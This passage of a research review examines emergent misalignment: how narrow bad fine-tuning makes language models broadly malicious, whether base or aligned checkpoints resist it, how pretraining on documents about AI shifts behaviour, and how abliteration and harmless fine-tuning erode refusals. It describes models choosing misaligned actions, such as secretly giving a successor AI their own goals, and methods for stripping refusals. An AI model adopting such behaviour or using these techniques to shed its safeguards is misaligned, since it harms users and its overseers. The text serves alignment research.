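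Evidence from other studies doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how misalignment passes from one model to another. They made an aligned model misaligned, then used it to teach a student that started from the original aligned model. In one version, the student learned by imitating the teacher's responses to harmless prompts. In another version, which was on-policy, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher supplied a probability for each token.

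The student picked up more misalignment when it trained on-policy, on its own responses, than in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. So learning from its own responses doesn't reliably protect a model that starts out aligned. But the teacher's token-by-token feedback contains much more information than a single reward, so the result also fits the idea that signal strength matters. Askin and colleagues always started the student from the aligned model, so they didn't test whether a helpful-only student would have become more misaligned.

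*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad responses written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B. The training included an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to behave that way in other situations. When tested with the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own responses and about 22% after training on Qwen's.

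The same model was trained on both sets of responses, so the source of the responses made a difference. But a model can usually predict its own responses more easily, so training on them may change its weights less. The strength of the training signal could therefore again explain the difference. The researchers didn't vary GPT-4.1's earlier safety training either.

A better test would compare safety-trained and helpful-only versions of models from the same family. Researchers could train each version on supplied bad answers, on bad answers it had written itself, and with reinforcement learning that rewards bad answers. If the safety-trained version resisted the last two kinds of training but not the first, that would support the on-policy explanation. Researchers could test the other explanation by varying the share of bad examples in the supervised data.

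### Why do some models seem immune?

A comparison of starting checkpoints could find no difference because the training data don't affect either model. This is a serious possibility with insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of the 12 openly published models they trained on such code.

The models had between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. The researchers trained each on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in a single pass of 43 steps, and trained a control version of each on secure code. They asked the models to complete each of 240 unfinished sentences three times. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For the large model DeepSeek-V3.1, the version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking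 the person down with a gun.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 being fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as consistently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure version with both of two random seeds. Three models scored significantly lower with only one seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both. These two models each have more than 200 billion weights, and the researchers concluded that larger models are more vulnerable.

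Other researchers have found emergent misalignment in much smaller models. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied models with as few as half a billion weights. Turner's team got models with as few as 14 billion weights to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Askin and colleagues also found broad misalignment in models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights.

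The different scoring methods probably don't explain the disagreement. Earlier researchers usually counted the share of misaligned responses, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores. When they repeated their analysis using the share of responses that scored below 3 out of 10, no run's classification changed. Their standard was stricter because it required a significant result with both seeds, but six of the 12 models didn't have a significant result with either seed.

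The training data are a better explanation. Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained their 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned, including one with only 4 billion parameters. The medical result is less surprising than the code result because several of the test's unfinished sentences concern human safety. A model that has learned to give reckless health advice could do badly on those without becoming generally malicious. On a separate test of truthfulness, only seven of the 12 models got significantly worse.

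Even the format of the training data can make a large difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the underlying content. For instance, they turned a chat reply expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into a Python function that returned the same sentence. These format changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

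Askin and colleagues found a related pattern when they separately varied the subject and the task, which was giving advice, tutoring, writing critiques or summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to questions with the same task on a different subject than to questions with a different task on the same subject. This may help explain why training on insecure code has a weaker effect than training on bad advice, since most tests of emergent misalignment consist of requests for advice or opinions.

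The length of training can also affect whether misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, among the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became significant. Misalignment from medical advice appeared much earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on risky financial advice and found that misalignment generally increased as the model got better at predicting the training data. A short run on insecure code could therefore make a model seem immune when more training would have made it misaligned.

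The role of model size is therefore uncertain. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice, but Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their two largest affected models or differences between model families could explain the code result. Larger models may be more vulnerable, but there is no reliable minimum size for misalignment.

### Base and aligned versions of the same model

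Zhang and colleagues mention that Betley and colleagues (2026) also found what seemed to be emergent misalignment in a pretrained model. This suggests that the effect doesn't require safety training, but it doesn't show whether a pretrained model is more or less vulnerable than its aligned counterpart.

The insecure code experiment provides some evidence because three of the model families included both a base model and the developer's own assistant. Schreiber and Goldstein used unfinished sentences partly so they could test both kinds of model in the same way, without a chat format. They didn't analyse these pairs as a test of the starting checkpoint, but their published results allow a comparison.

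The table shows how much lower each model scored after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, in points out of 10. A larger difference means more emergent misalignment, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Model family | Base, first seed | Base, second seed | Aligned, first seed | Aligned, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 3.06* | 4.42* |
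| Qwen3-30B | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | No result | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The aligned DeepSeek model was about twice as badly affected as its base model. In Qwen, the base model was affected more, while neither Llama model showed a significant effect. In another comparison, the Llama-3.1-70B base model did worse than the assistant Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging 1.5 points compared with about zero, but this comparison is less exact because the assistant comes from a later release.

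Some of these differences could be noise. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.27 points for each Qwen result. The 0.4-point gap between the two Qwen averages is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's gap is larger, at 1.9 points, but the standard error of the base model's average alone is about 0.7. These calculations only cover variation between responses. Two training seeds are too few to estimate variation between runs, and the aligned DeepSeek model's two results differ by 1.4 points.

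In the medical experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein also compared when misalignment became significant in each pair. The base versions of DeepSeek and Qwen became misaligned sooner than the aligned versions. The DeepSeek base model had no safe checkpoint, whereas the aligned one was still safe at step 3. Qwen's last safe checkpoint was step 1 for the base model and step 4 for the aligned one. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with the base model safe until step 4 and the aligned one until step 2. DeepSeek's aligned version was more vulnerable to insecure code than its base version, even though it took longer to become misaligned on medical advice.

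These pairs still don't isolate safety training, because the developers had also taught the aligned models to follow instructions and hold conversations. The researchers also chose each model's learning rate separately, so the models in a pair may have had different training settings.

Askin and colleagues found some evidence that bad training does more damage to models that start out better aligned. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks, each with two valid answers, and arbitrarily labelled one of the answers as misaligned. The more reliably the model had learned the aligned answer to a task, the more widely the misaligned answer spread when they trained the model to give it instead. But they used only six tasks, and neither answer was harmful.

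Schreiber and Goldstein report that, across 12 open models, those with higher initial alignment scores lost more alignment after training on insecure code (correlation −0.60). Part of this may be arithmetic, because a model that starts with a high score has further to fall. Initial alignment did not predict the difference between the versions trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code (correlation −0.15). The researchers suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general, and that insecure code adds roughly the same amount of harm whatever the model's initial alignment.

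## How much of pretraining survives later training?

Pretraining on different text can make two base models of the same size behave quite differently after identical fine-tuning, so a study should specify which base model it starts from. In the clearest experiment so far, a model pretrained with added documents about well-behaved AI systems chose misaligned actions 9% of the time after assistant training, compared with 34% for a model that received the same assistant training but was pretrained without those documents. In smaller experiments, however, values that researchers instilled before assistant training faded after a few thousand ordinary examples.

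### Adding documents about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, including fiction and research about systems that deceive their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text influences how a model behaves when its prompt describes it as an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, and varied only the material about AI.

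One model received the ordinary, unfiltered text. For another, the team replaced about 9% of the documents, which it identified using a list of AI-related terms. Two more models received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or, secretly, the AI's own goals. For 2,671 scenarios, the team had generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so those scenarios test whether the effect generalises.

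All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, including safety examples, followed by direct preference optimization. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the first group of scenarios. The columns for base and post-trained models aren't directly comparable because the post-trained models' prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, while the base models had a plainer prompt.

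| Change to the AI-related text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned AI added in a final 1 billion tokens | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI added in a final 1 billion tokens | 74% | 43% |

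The aligned documents also helped in the textbook scenarios, where the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 7% of the time after post-training, compared with 31% for the unfiltered model. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding them only at the end of pretraining also worked, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

However, the test measures which of two described actions a model picks, which may not predict what it would do in a real task. The effect may also be narrow, since post-training removed most of the differences the team found on personality questionnaires. Tice and colleagues also tested two released assistants from another developer, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, which scored 8% and 13% with the same prompt. A model can therefore score low without these added documents, although the OLMo models had different pretraining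 and more extensive post-training.

The result also doesn't show what would happen in helpful-only fine-tuning. The team's post-training included safety examples and never rewarded compliance with harmful requests, so it was less likely to counteract what the model had learned from the aligned documents.

### Why did extra misaligned text seem to help?

The model with misaligned documents throughout its pretraining had a higher misalignment rate than the unfiltered model before post-training (51% against 45%) but a lower one afterwards (21% against 34%). Choosing the base model with the lower rate would therefore have produced the more misaligned assistant.

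Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour early in training might help post-training target that behaviour. On this view, a model that has learned to represent deception distinctly could more easily learn to avoid it. This is plausible, but the same kind of documents had the opposite effect when the team added them late, leaving the assistants at 42% and 43%. Those models received about a tenth as many of the documents, so either timing or quantity could explain the difference.

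The model's misalignment rate also fell substantially early in mid-training, before post-training began, even though the proportion of misaligned documents hadn't changed. The team has no clear explanation for this. They had enough compute for only one pretraining run per mixture, at about 20,000 GPU hours, so the low final score could be specific to that run. Their error bars account for different wordings of the test prompts, but not for variation between runs.

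### Putting refusals into pretraining

Developers can also use pretraining to teach a model about harmful requests directly. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web documents for harmfulness and rewrote many of the moderately harmful ones to explain the risks. They turned the worst into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into educational texts about why the behaviour is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages.

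The team tested the base models before any assistant training by turning harmful requests into unfinished passages and measuring how often each model completed them harmfully. The rate was 44% for a model with standard pretraining and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. The team reports rates near zero for both after supervised training that included refusals, so testing only at this later stage would have suggested that the pretraining didn't matter.

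The difference returned when the team fine-tuned the assistants on school maths problems. The standard model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the safety-pretrained model with about 8%. The next table shows the rate after maths training as the researchers added each part of their method.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
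| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | About 8% |

The last figure may partly reflect how the model generates text, since the method can also use the tags to reject continuations that are likely to be unsafe.

These results could help explain why some aligned models lose their refusals after harmless fine-tuning while others keep them. Two assistants can seem equally safe at release but depend to different degrees on a thin layer of refusal training. The exact size of the drop in safety is uncertain. Maini and colleagues describe the standard model's compliance rate before maths training as near zero, but they also report that the training nearly quadrupled it to 38.8%, which would imply a starting rate of about 10%.

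A base model pretrained on refusal dialogues has had a form of safety training, even though it has never been through an assistant stage. Someone building a helpful-only model from it might have more refusals to overcome than they would with an ordinary base model.

### Why removing unsafe text may not be enough

In *Safety Pretraining*, keeping only the safest pretraining text made the models slightly less safe after fine-tuning. The team thinks this is because a model that never sees harmful material can't learn how to respond to it.

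According to *Beyond Safe Data*, filtering can also fail because a model may work out harmful answers from harmless text. To test this, researchers invented a world of drugs and their effects and pretrained very small models on descriptions of it. They counted text explaining that a drug can cause heart failure as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but counted text answering a request for a drug that would cause heart failure as harmful.

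The researchers removed all the harmful answers but kept the descriptions of side effects. After later training on harmless data, the model still gave harmful answers to 43.2% of the test requests, apparently because it had learned to use the descriptions in reverse. Rewriting the harmful answers as warnings was less effective, leaving the rate at 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

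The paper's own method inserts short judgments throughout the pretraining text that label the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. It reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2% and kept accuracy on safe questions at 75%. In a larger experiment with real web text and 1.7-billion-parameter models, models trained this way also resisted attacks better than ordinarily pretrained ones. These results suggest that a base model pretrained on filtered data may still be able to answer harmful requests, so its developer can't assume that it has no harmful abilities for helpful-only training to bring out.

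### Do these refusals survive a direct edit?

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) applied abliteration to several models from the safety-pretraining project, removing a refusal-related direction from their activations as they generated responses. The models all used the SmolLM2 architecture, but their pretraining included different parts of the safety method.

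The edit removed many refusals from the models with simpler forms of safety pretraining, such as filtering alone or filtering plus rewritten text. The model trained on the full combination of safety data mostly kept refusing harmful requests. The researchers conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the relevant information more widely through the model, so removing one direction has less effect.

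The evidence for this explanation is weak. The team tested each model on only 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and reported no error bars. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the results don't reliably rank models with similar rates. All the SmolLM2 models had also received instruction tuning, so the test doesn't separate the effect of pretraining on refusals from that of instruction tuning.

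The way the team chose the direction is another problem. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Agnihotri and colleagues describe subtracting each group's own average first:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i - \mu_{g(i)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for prompt $i$ and $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the average for its group, harmful or harmless. They then chose the direction along which the remaining activations varied most. But the subtraction gives both groups an average of zero, which removes the difference between their averages. The chosen direction may still influence refusals, as it evidently did in several models, but it isn't necessarily the most important one. A model that kept refusing could have had a single strong refusal direction that the edit missed.

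### When ordinary training erodes an earlier value

Helpful-only fine-tuning usually includes a lot of ordinary helpfulness data as well as answers to harmful requests. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the ordinary data erode compassion for animals that a model learned earlier. Common assistant datasets rarely teach or discourage this value directly.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 3,000 synthetic documents about animal welfare. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests and answers from the Dolly dataset and another on 5,000 coding examples. A judge model graded responses to questions involving animals, checking, for instance, whether they considered suffering or suggested less harmful options.

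Before the later training, the model scored 60.2% on the English questions. The copy trained on helpfulness data scored 35.7%, while the copy trained on code scored 65.2%, not significantly different from the original. When a farmer asked how to manage wild horses on his land, the helpfulness-trained copy gave only practical advice about culling and fencing. The code-trained copy also presented culling as an option, but discussed its ethics and mentioned fertility control.

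Reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts reduced the score further, to 15.4% with helpfulness data and 30.3% with coding data. Coding data therefore preserved the value in supervised fine-tuning but not in reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different reward models, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gap between their scores.

Helpfulness training on Dolly may have lowered the scores by making the model worse at answering carefully, rather than by weakening its compassion in particular. On control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that clearly can't feel, the score fell from 56% to 22% after Dolly training and rose to 78% after coding training. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and also note that without a third kind of data they can't tell whether coding protects values or helpfulness data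 damage them. Training a Llama model on the same two datasets, but without the animal-welfare documents, would also help by showing how much the datasets change the score when there is no instilled value to lose.

The study's evidence on broader moral reasoning is even less certain. On 67 English questions, the coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points in one evaluation but by only 2.8 points in another. The study attributes the disappearance of this advantage across several languages to the coding model's weak answers in Hindi, but that can't explain why the two English results differ so much. The gap on the animal questions was more stable, at about 30 points in both evaluations.

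### Why do some values last longer?

In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, an instilled value also faded quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of a Llama assistant on documents about animal welfare and another on questions and answers on the same subject. At first, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% for compassion and the other scored 40.4%. After both were trained on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, so the copy trained on documents had lost its advantage.

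This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect of added documents survived training on millions of conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the starting checkpoint may explain the difference, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while *Alignment Pretraining* added its documents before assistant training. If so, values last longer when a model learns them before it learns to be an assistant.

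But the two researchers describe another of their experiments as starting from the Llama base model, and ordinary supervised training greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of later training can't explain the conflict either, since the model in *Alignment Pretraining* received far more. The amount of earlier training might explain it, because the animal-welfare documents contained about five million tokens, while even the shortest version of the intervention in *Alignment Pretraining* used about 500 million.

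The tests also differ. A model can keep choosing the better of two written options even after later training makes it less likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Giving the animal-welfare models a two-option test and the *Alignment Pretraining* models an open-ended one would help show whether a model has lost a value or only changed how it answers.

The effect of reinforcement learning is also unclear. It didn't reduce compassion in the experiment that started from the Llama base model, but it caused the largest losses in *Helpfulness Hurts*. Both teams used an OpenAssistant reward model for general helpfulness, so the choice of reward model doesn't obviously explain the disagreement.

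### Does a misaligned model revert to its base model?

If post-training only covers up what a model learned in pretraining, further fine-tuning might uncover it. The results in *Safety Pretraining* fit this idea fairly well. After maths training, the two kinds of model gave harmful answers 38.8% and about 8% of the time, close to the 44% and 11% of their base models. But the base models completed passages while the assistants answered requests, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence.

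*Alignment Pretraining* found no such return. The team fine-tuned its finished assistants on about 1.9 million harmless conversations, mostly multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training and didn't move back towards those of their base models. Whether harmless fine-tuning brings back earlier behaviour may therefore depend on the behaviour, the post-training and the new data.

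Emergent misalignment is harder to explain as reversion to the base model. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their four main models on the three kinds of bad advice used by Turner and colleagues. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one with added documents about aligned AI. If fine-tuning on bad advice simply returned a model to its base state, this model should have stayed mostly aligned, because its base version chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time. This isn't conclusive, because emergent misalignment involves open-ended answers and the base model's score comes from two-option questions. But the result does show that good behaviour in the base model isn't enough to prevent emergent misalignment.

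Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the corresponding pretrained model. They had each model answer the same questions many times, and a judge scored each response for harmlessness. They then checked whether the scores differed overall, and whether the same questions produced bad answers from both the misaligned and pretrained models.

| Question set | Questions | Misaligned models | Share with different average scores | Share with a significant correlation | Average correlation |
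|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier misalignment tests | 24 | 16 | 31% | 0% | 0.28 |
| General user questions | 1,414 | 5 | 60% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 7 | 100% | 86% | 0.30 |

On the harmfulness questions, all seven misaligned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained model, so they had not simply reverted to it. On both larger sets, most of the misaligned models also differed from the pretrained model in how much their answers to the same question varied.

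The correlations show that the models still had something in common. With a correlation of 0.30, the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. The small set had a similar average correlation, but with only 24 questions, a correlation would need to be about 0.52 to pass the team's significance threshold.

The correlations for the general questions also differed widely between models. With 1,414 questions, a correlation of only about 0.07 would be significant, yet two of the five models had no significant correlation. The other three must therefore have averaged about 0.45 for the overall average to reach 0.30. Some misaligned models may resemble the pretrained model much more than others.

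Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that a model had partly reverted, because two unrelated models could do badly on the same questions. A question about taking revenge on a colleague gives any model more opportunity to be harmful than a question about boiling an egg. Comparing each misaligned model with a pretrained model from a different family would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions.

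### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether activations recorded before the bad training could predict which questions would later produce harmful answers. They ran the pretrained model and the original assistant on each question, without generating a response, and measured how strongly the activations pointed along 150 directions:

$$z_{ij} = (a_i^\top d_j)^2$$

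Here $a_i$ is the activation for question $i$ and $d_j$ is one of the directions. The team gave these 150 numbers to a regression method that keeps only the most useful ones, and trained it to predict the misaligned model's score on each question. They measured its accuracy on questions left out of the training:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

The actual score for a question is $s_i$, the predicted score is $\hat s_i$ and the average score is $\bar s$. An $R^2$ of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. The $R^2$ values were between 0.2 and 0.5, and shuffling the scores showed that chance was very unlikely to produce predictions this good.

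This adds information to the correlations because it uses what the earlier model computes about a question rather than how it answers. A pretrained model might answer two questions equally safely but represent one as a request for medical advice and the other as a request for a recipe. If the later training involves bad medical advice, that difference could help predict which answer will get worse.

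Those activations may predict the misalignment without causing it. They contain information about a question's subject and wording, which the regression could be using to identify the kinds of question that usually lead to harmful answers. Someone who sorted the questions by subject might also make useful predictions, without knowing anything about the model. The original assistant's activations worked as predictors too, so the result doesn't show that pretraining is the source.

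The earlier model's influence can't be the whole explanation either. As the researchers point out, fine-tuning the same assistant on different bad datasets doesn't make it misaligned on nearly the same questions each time. To test for a cause, they would need to change the relevant activations before or during the bad training, keep the questions and training data the same, and check whether different answers became harmful.

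## Why would narrow training spread into broad misalignment?

A model trained on bad car advice can become malicious in general, instead of only getting worse at car advice. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which have different implications for whether a base model is a safer starting point than an aligned one. The best-supported explanation is that the training makes the model write as a different character. The loss of safety training can't be the whole cause, because models that never had any also become misaligned. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that were already assistants, so most predictions about base models are inferences.

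### Looking for the persona inside the model

To find out what bad advice changes inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often describe what one responds to, such as sarcasm or legal language. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, and an activation $h$ is roughly the sum of these directions, weighted by how active each feature is:

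$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The team trained the autoencoder on activations from the GPT-4o base model because they expected the important features to form during pretraining. They then applied it to the chat model before and after training on bad advice. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their average activity rose on the 44 misalignment prompts, and kept the top 1,000.

A feature's activity could rise without having any effect on behaviour, so the next step was to test for causes by steering. The researchers added a multiple $s$ of one feature's direction to the activations at every token:

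$$h' = h + s\,d_i$$

They selected ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when $s$ was positive and made the misaligned models behave better when $s$ was negative, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

The strongest was a feature called the toxic persona. In pretraining text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The features also caused different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. Bad training therefore seems to bring out a mixture of characters rather than a single evil persona.

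In the team's persona account, training can easily make the bad answers in its data more likely by making a character who gives terrible advice more active. That character has other habits, which then appear in unrelated conversations. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Some models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

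In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four openly published assistants. They compared a model trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good answers about the same subject, to cancel out changes that any training on that subject would cause. In the misaligned models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

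Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Some of the steered answers included a disclaimer that the suggestions were hypothetical. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so changing the activations isn't enough by itself to cause misalignment.

Still, only about 20% of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked as likely causes of misalignment produced it. How much a feature changed during training also didn't predict how strongly it steered the model. The experiments show that persona features can cause misalignment, but provide weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes it through those features.

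### A weaker helpful assistant

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Many respond to answers in question-and-answer text or to practical advice. The feature whose activity fell most responds to clear, explanatory writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherence below 1%.

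Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when the researchers suppressed them. The toxic persona and similar features could both restore good behaviour and make the original model misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour and that the assistant features protect against it.

If this is right, weakening the assistant makes it easier for another character to take over, but something also has to make that character likely. This could matter for base models, which have had no assistant training to strengthen the protective features. But the autoencoder found these features in a base model, so pretraining must produce them in some form. These experiments don't show how well the features protect a model before assistant training.

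### Training as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a more general version of the persona account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They describe the assistant as a character the model has learned to write, and each training example as evidence about that character. To predict how training on a response will generalise, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that response to that request.

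They put this in words, but it has the form of Bayes' rule. For a character $k$, a request $x$ and a response $y$,

$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

Suppose a malicious programmer puts a security hole in requested code half the time, and a conscientious one does so 1% of the time. One insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the malicious programmer, rather than the conscientious one, wrote it by 50. If the user asked for insecure code to test a security scanner, both programmers would supply it about equally often, and the odds would barely change.

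The best evidence for this is an experiment by Betley and colleagues. Training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, but training on the same code didn't when the user's prompt gave an educational reason for wanting it. The responses were identical, so they alone can't explain the difference.

The formula also suggests that the starting checkpoint should matter most when the training examples are few or ambiguous. Suppose the odds of the malicious character are 1 to 100 in one model and 1 to 10,000 in another. After one insecure answer, its probability is 33% in the first model and 0.5% in the second. After three, the probabilities are over 99.9% and about 93%. With thousands of examples, the starting odds would make almost no difference. That fits the finding that ordinary and helpful-only GPT-4o became about equally misaligned after supervised training on entirely bad advice.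 Real examples resemble each other, so the evidence would accumulate more slowly than this, but the same pattern should hold.

*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* (2026) reports a small test that shows how difficult it is to judge in advance how strongly training data points to a bad character. After researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on 3,000 conversations that strongly disregarded people's privacy, the share of its answers that were misaligned rose from 0.25% to 11.25%. Weaker privacy violations and reckless autonomous actions caused no increase. A persona account can explain this, because the weaker examples could come from a careless assistant, but it could also have explained the opposite result. The researchers themselves were a little surprised. They would have needed to rate the strength of each dataset's evidence before training on it.

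Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. They also warn that features which survive from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret. If so, studies of features would make the persona account look more complete than it is.

### Is general harm easier to learn?

A second explanation is that the training data contain no examples of good behavior outside the narrow subject. If every example contains bad car advice, a model can fit them by learning to give bad advice about cars or bad advice in general. The narrow solution needs an extra condition, that the advice should be bad only when the subject is cars. Training doesn't reward the model for learning that condition, because no example shows good advice about anything else.

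Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found that models trained on different bad datasets converge on a shared representation of misalignment. They also found that the general solution was more stable than the narrow one, reached a lower training loss and had more influence on how the model handled pretraining text. This is compatible with the persona account, since an existing character could make the general solution easy to reach.

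Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The largest gap in behavior shrank as they sampled more answers, so the apparent successes were probably mostly noise. They tested only one model on one dataset this way, and a different kind of intervention might work.

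In reinforcement learning, a single reward per answer is enough to produce misalignment. Wang and colleagues argue that misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The result is some indirect evidence that such a representation exists.

The timing is harder to explain, because Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned most of the insecure-code task before they became significantly misaligned. Training might still eventually favour the general solution, but then the fact that a solution is easier to learn doesn't mean that models learn it sooner.

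Li and colleagues dispute the claim that misalignment has one shared representation. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned.

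This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result that the toxic persona is active in every misaligned GPT-4o they examined, including the one trained on code. The two studies used different models, which may be enough to explain the conflict, but their methods also differ. A direction based on average activations can include the style of the answers as well as their malice, so a model that drifts into writing code could have a very different direction from another model even if both share a toxic feature. Still, Li and colleagues' results show that a single direction can't correct every case of misalignment.

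### Losing earlier safety training

Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) treats emergent misalignment as an instance of this. Giordani (2025) makes the fullest case for the idea in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, arguing that training on insecure code wears away a model's alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return.

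Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and a misaligned version made by training the assistant on insecure code. In one test, the base and misaligned versions both gave a much higher probability than the assistant did to a sentence about wishing to kill dangerous humans. Their predictions for the next word after "I wish I could" were also more spread out, while the assistant strongly favoured words such as "help".

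He then used activations to define an alignment direction at each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{assistant}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{base}}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is a model's average activation on the insecure-code examples. The misaligned model's position along this direction was close to the assistant's in the early layers and moved towards the base model's in later layers.

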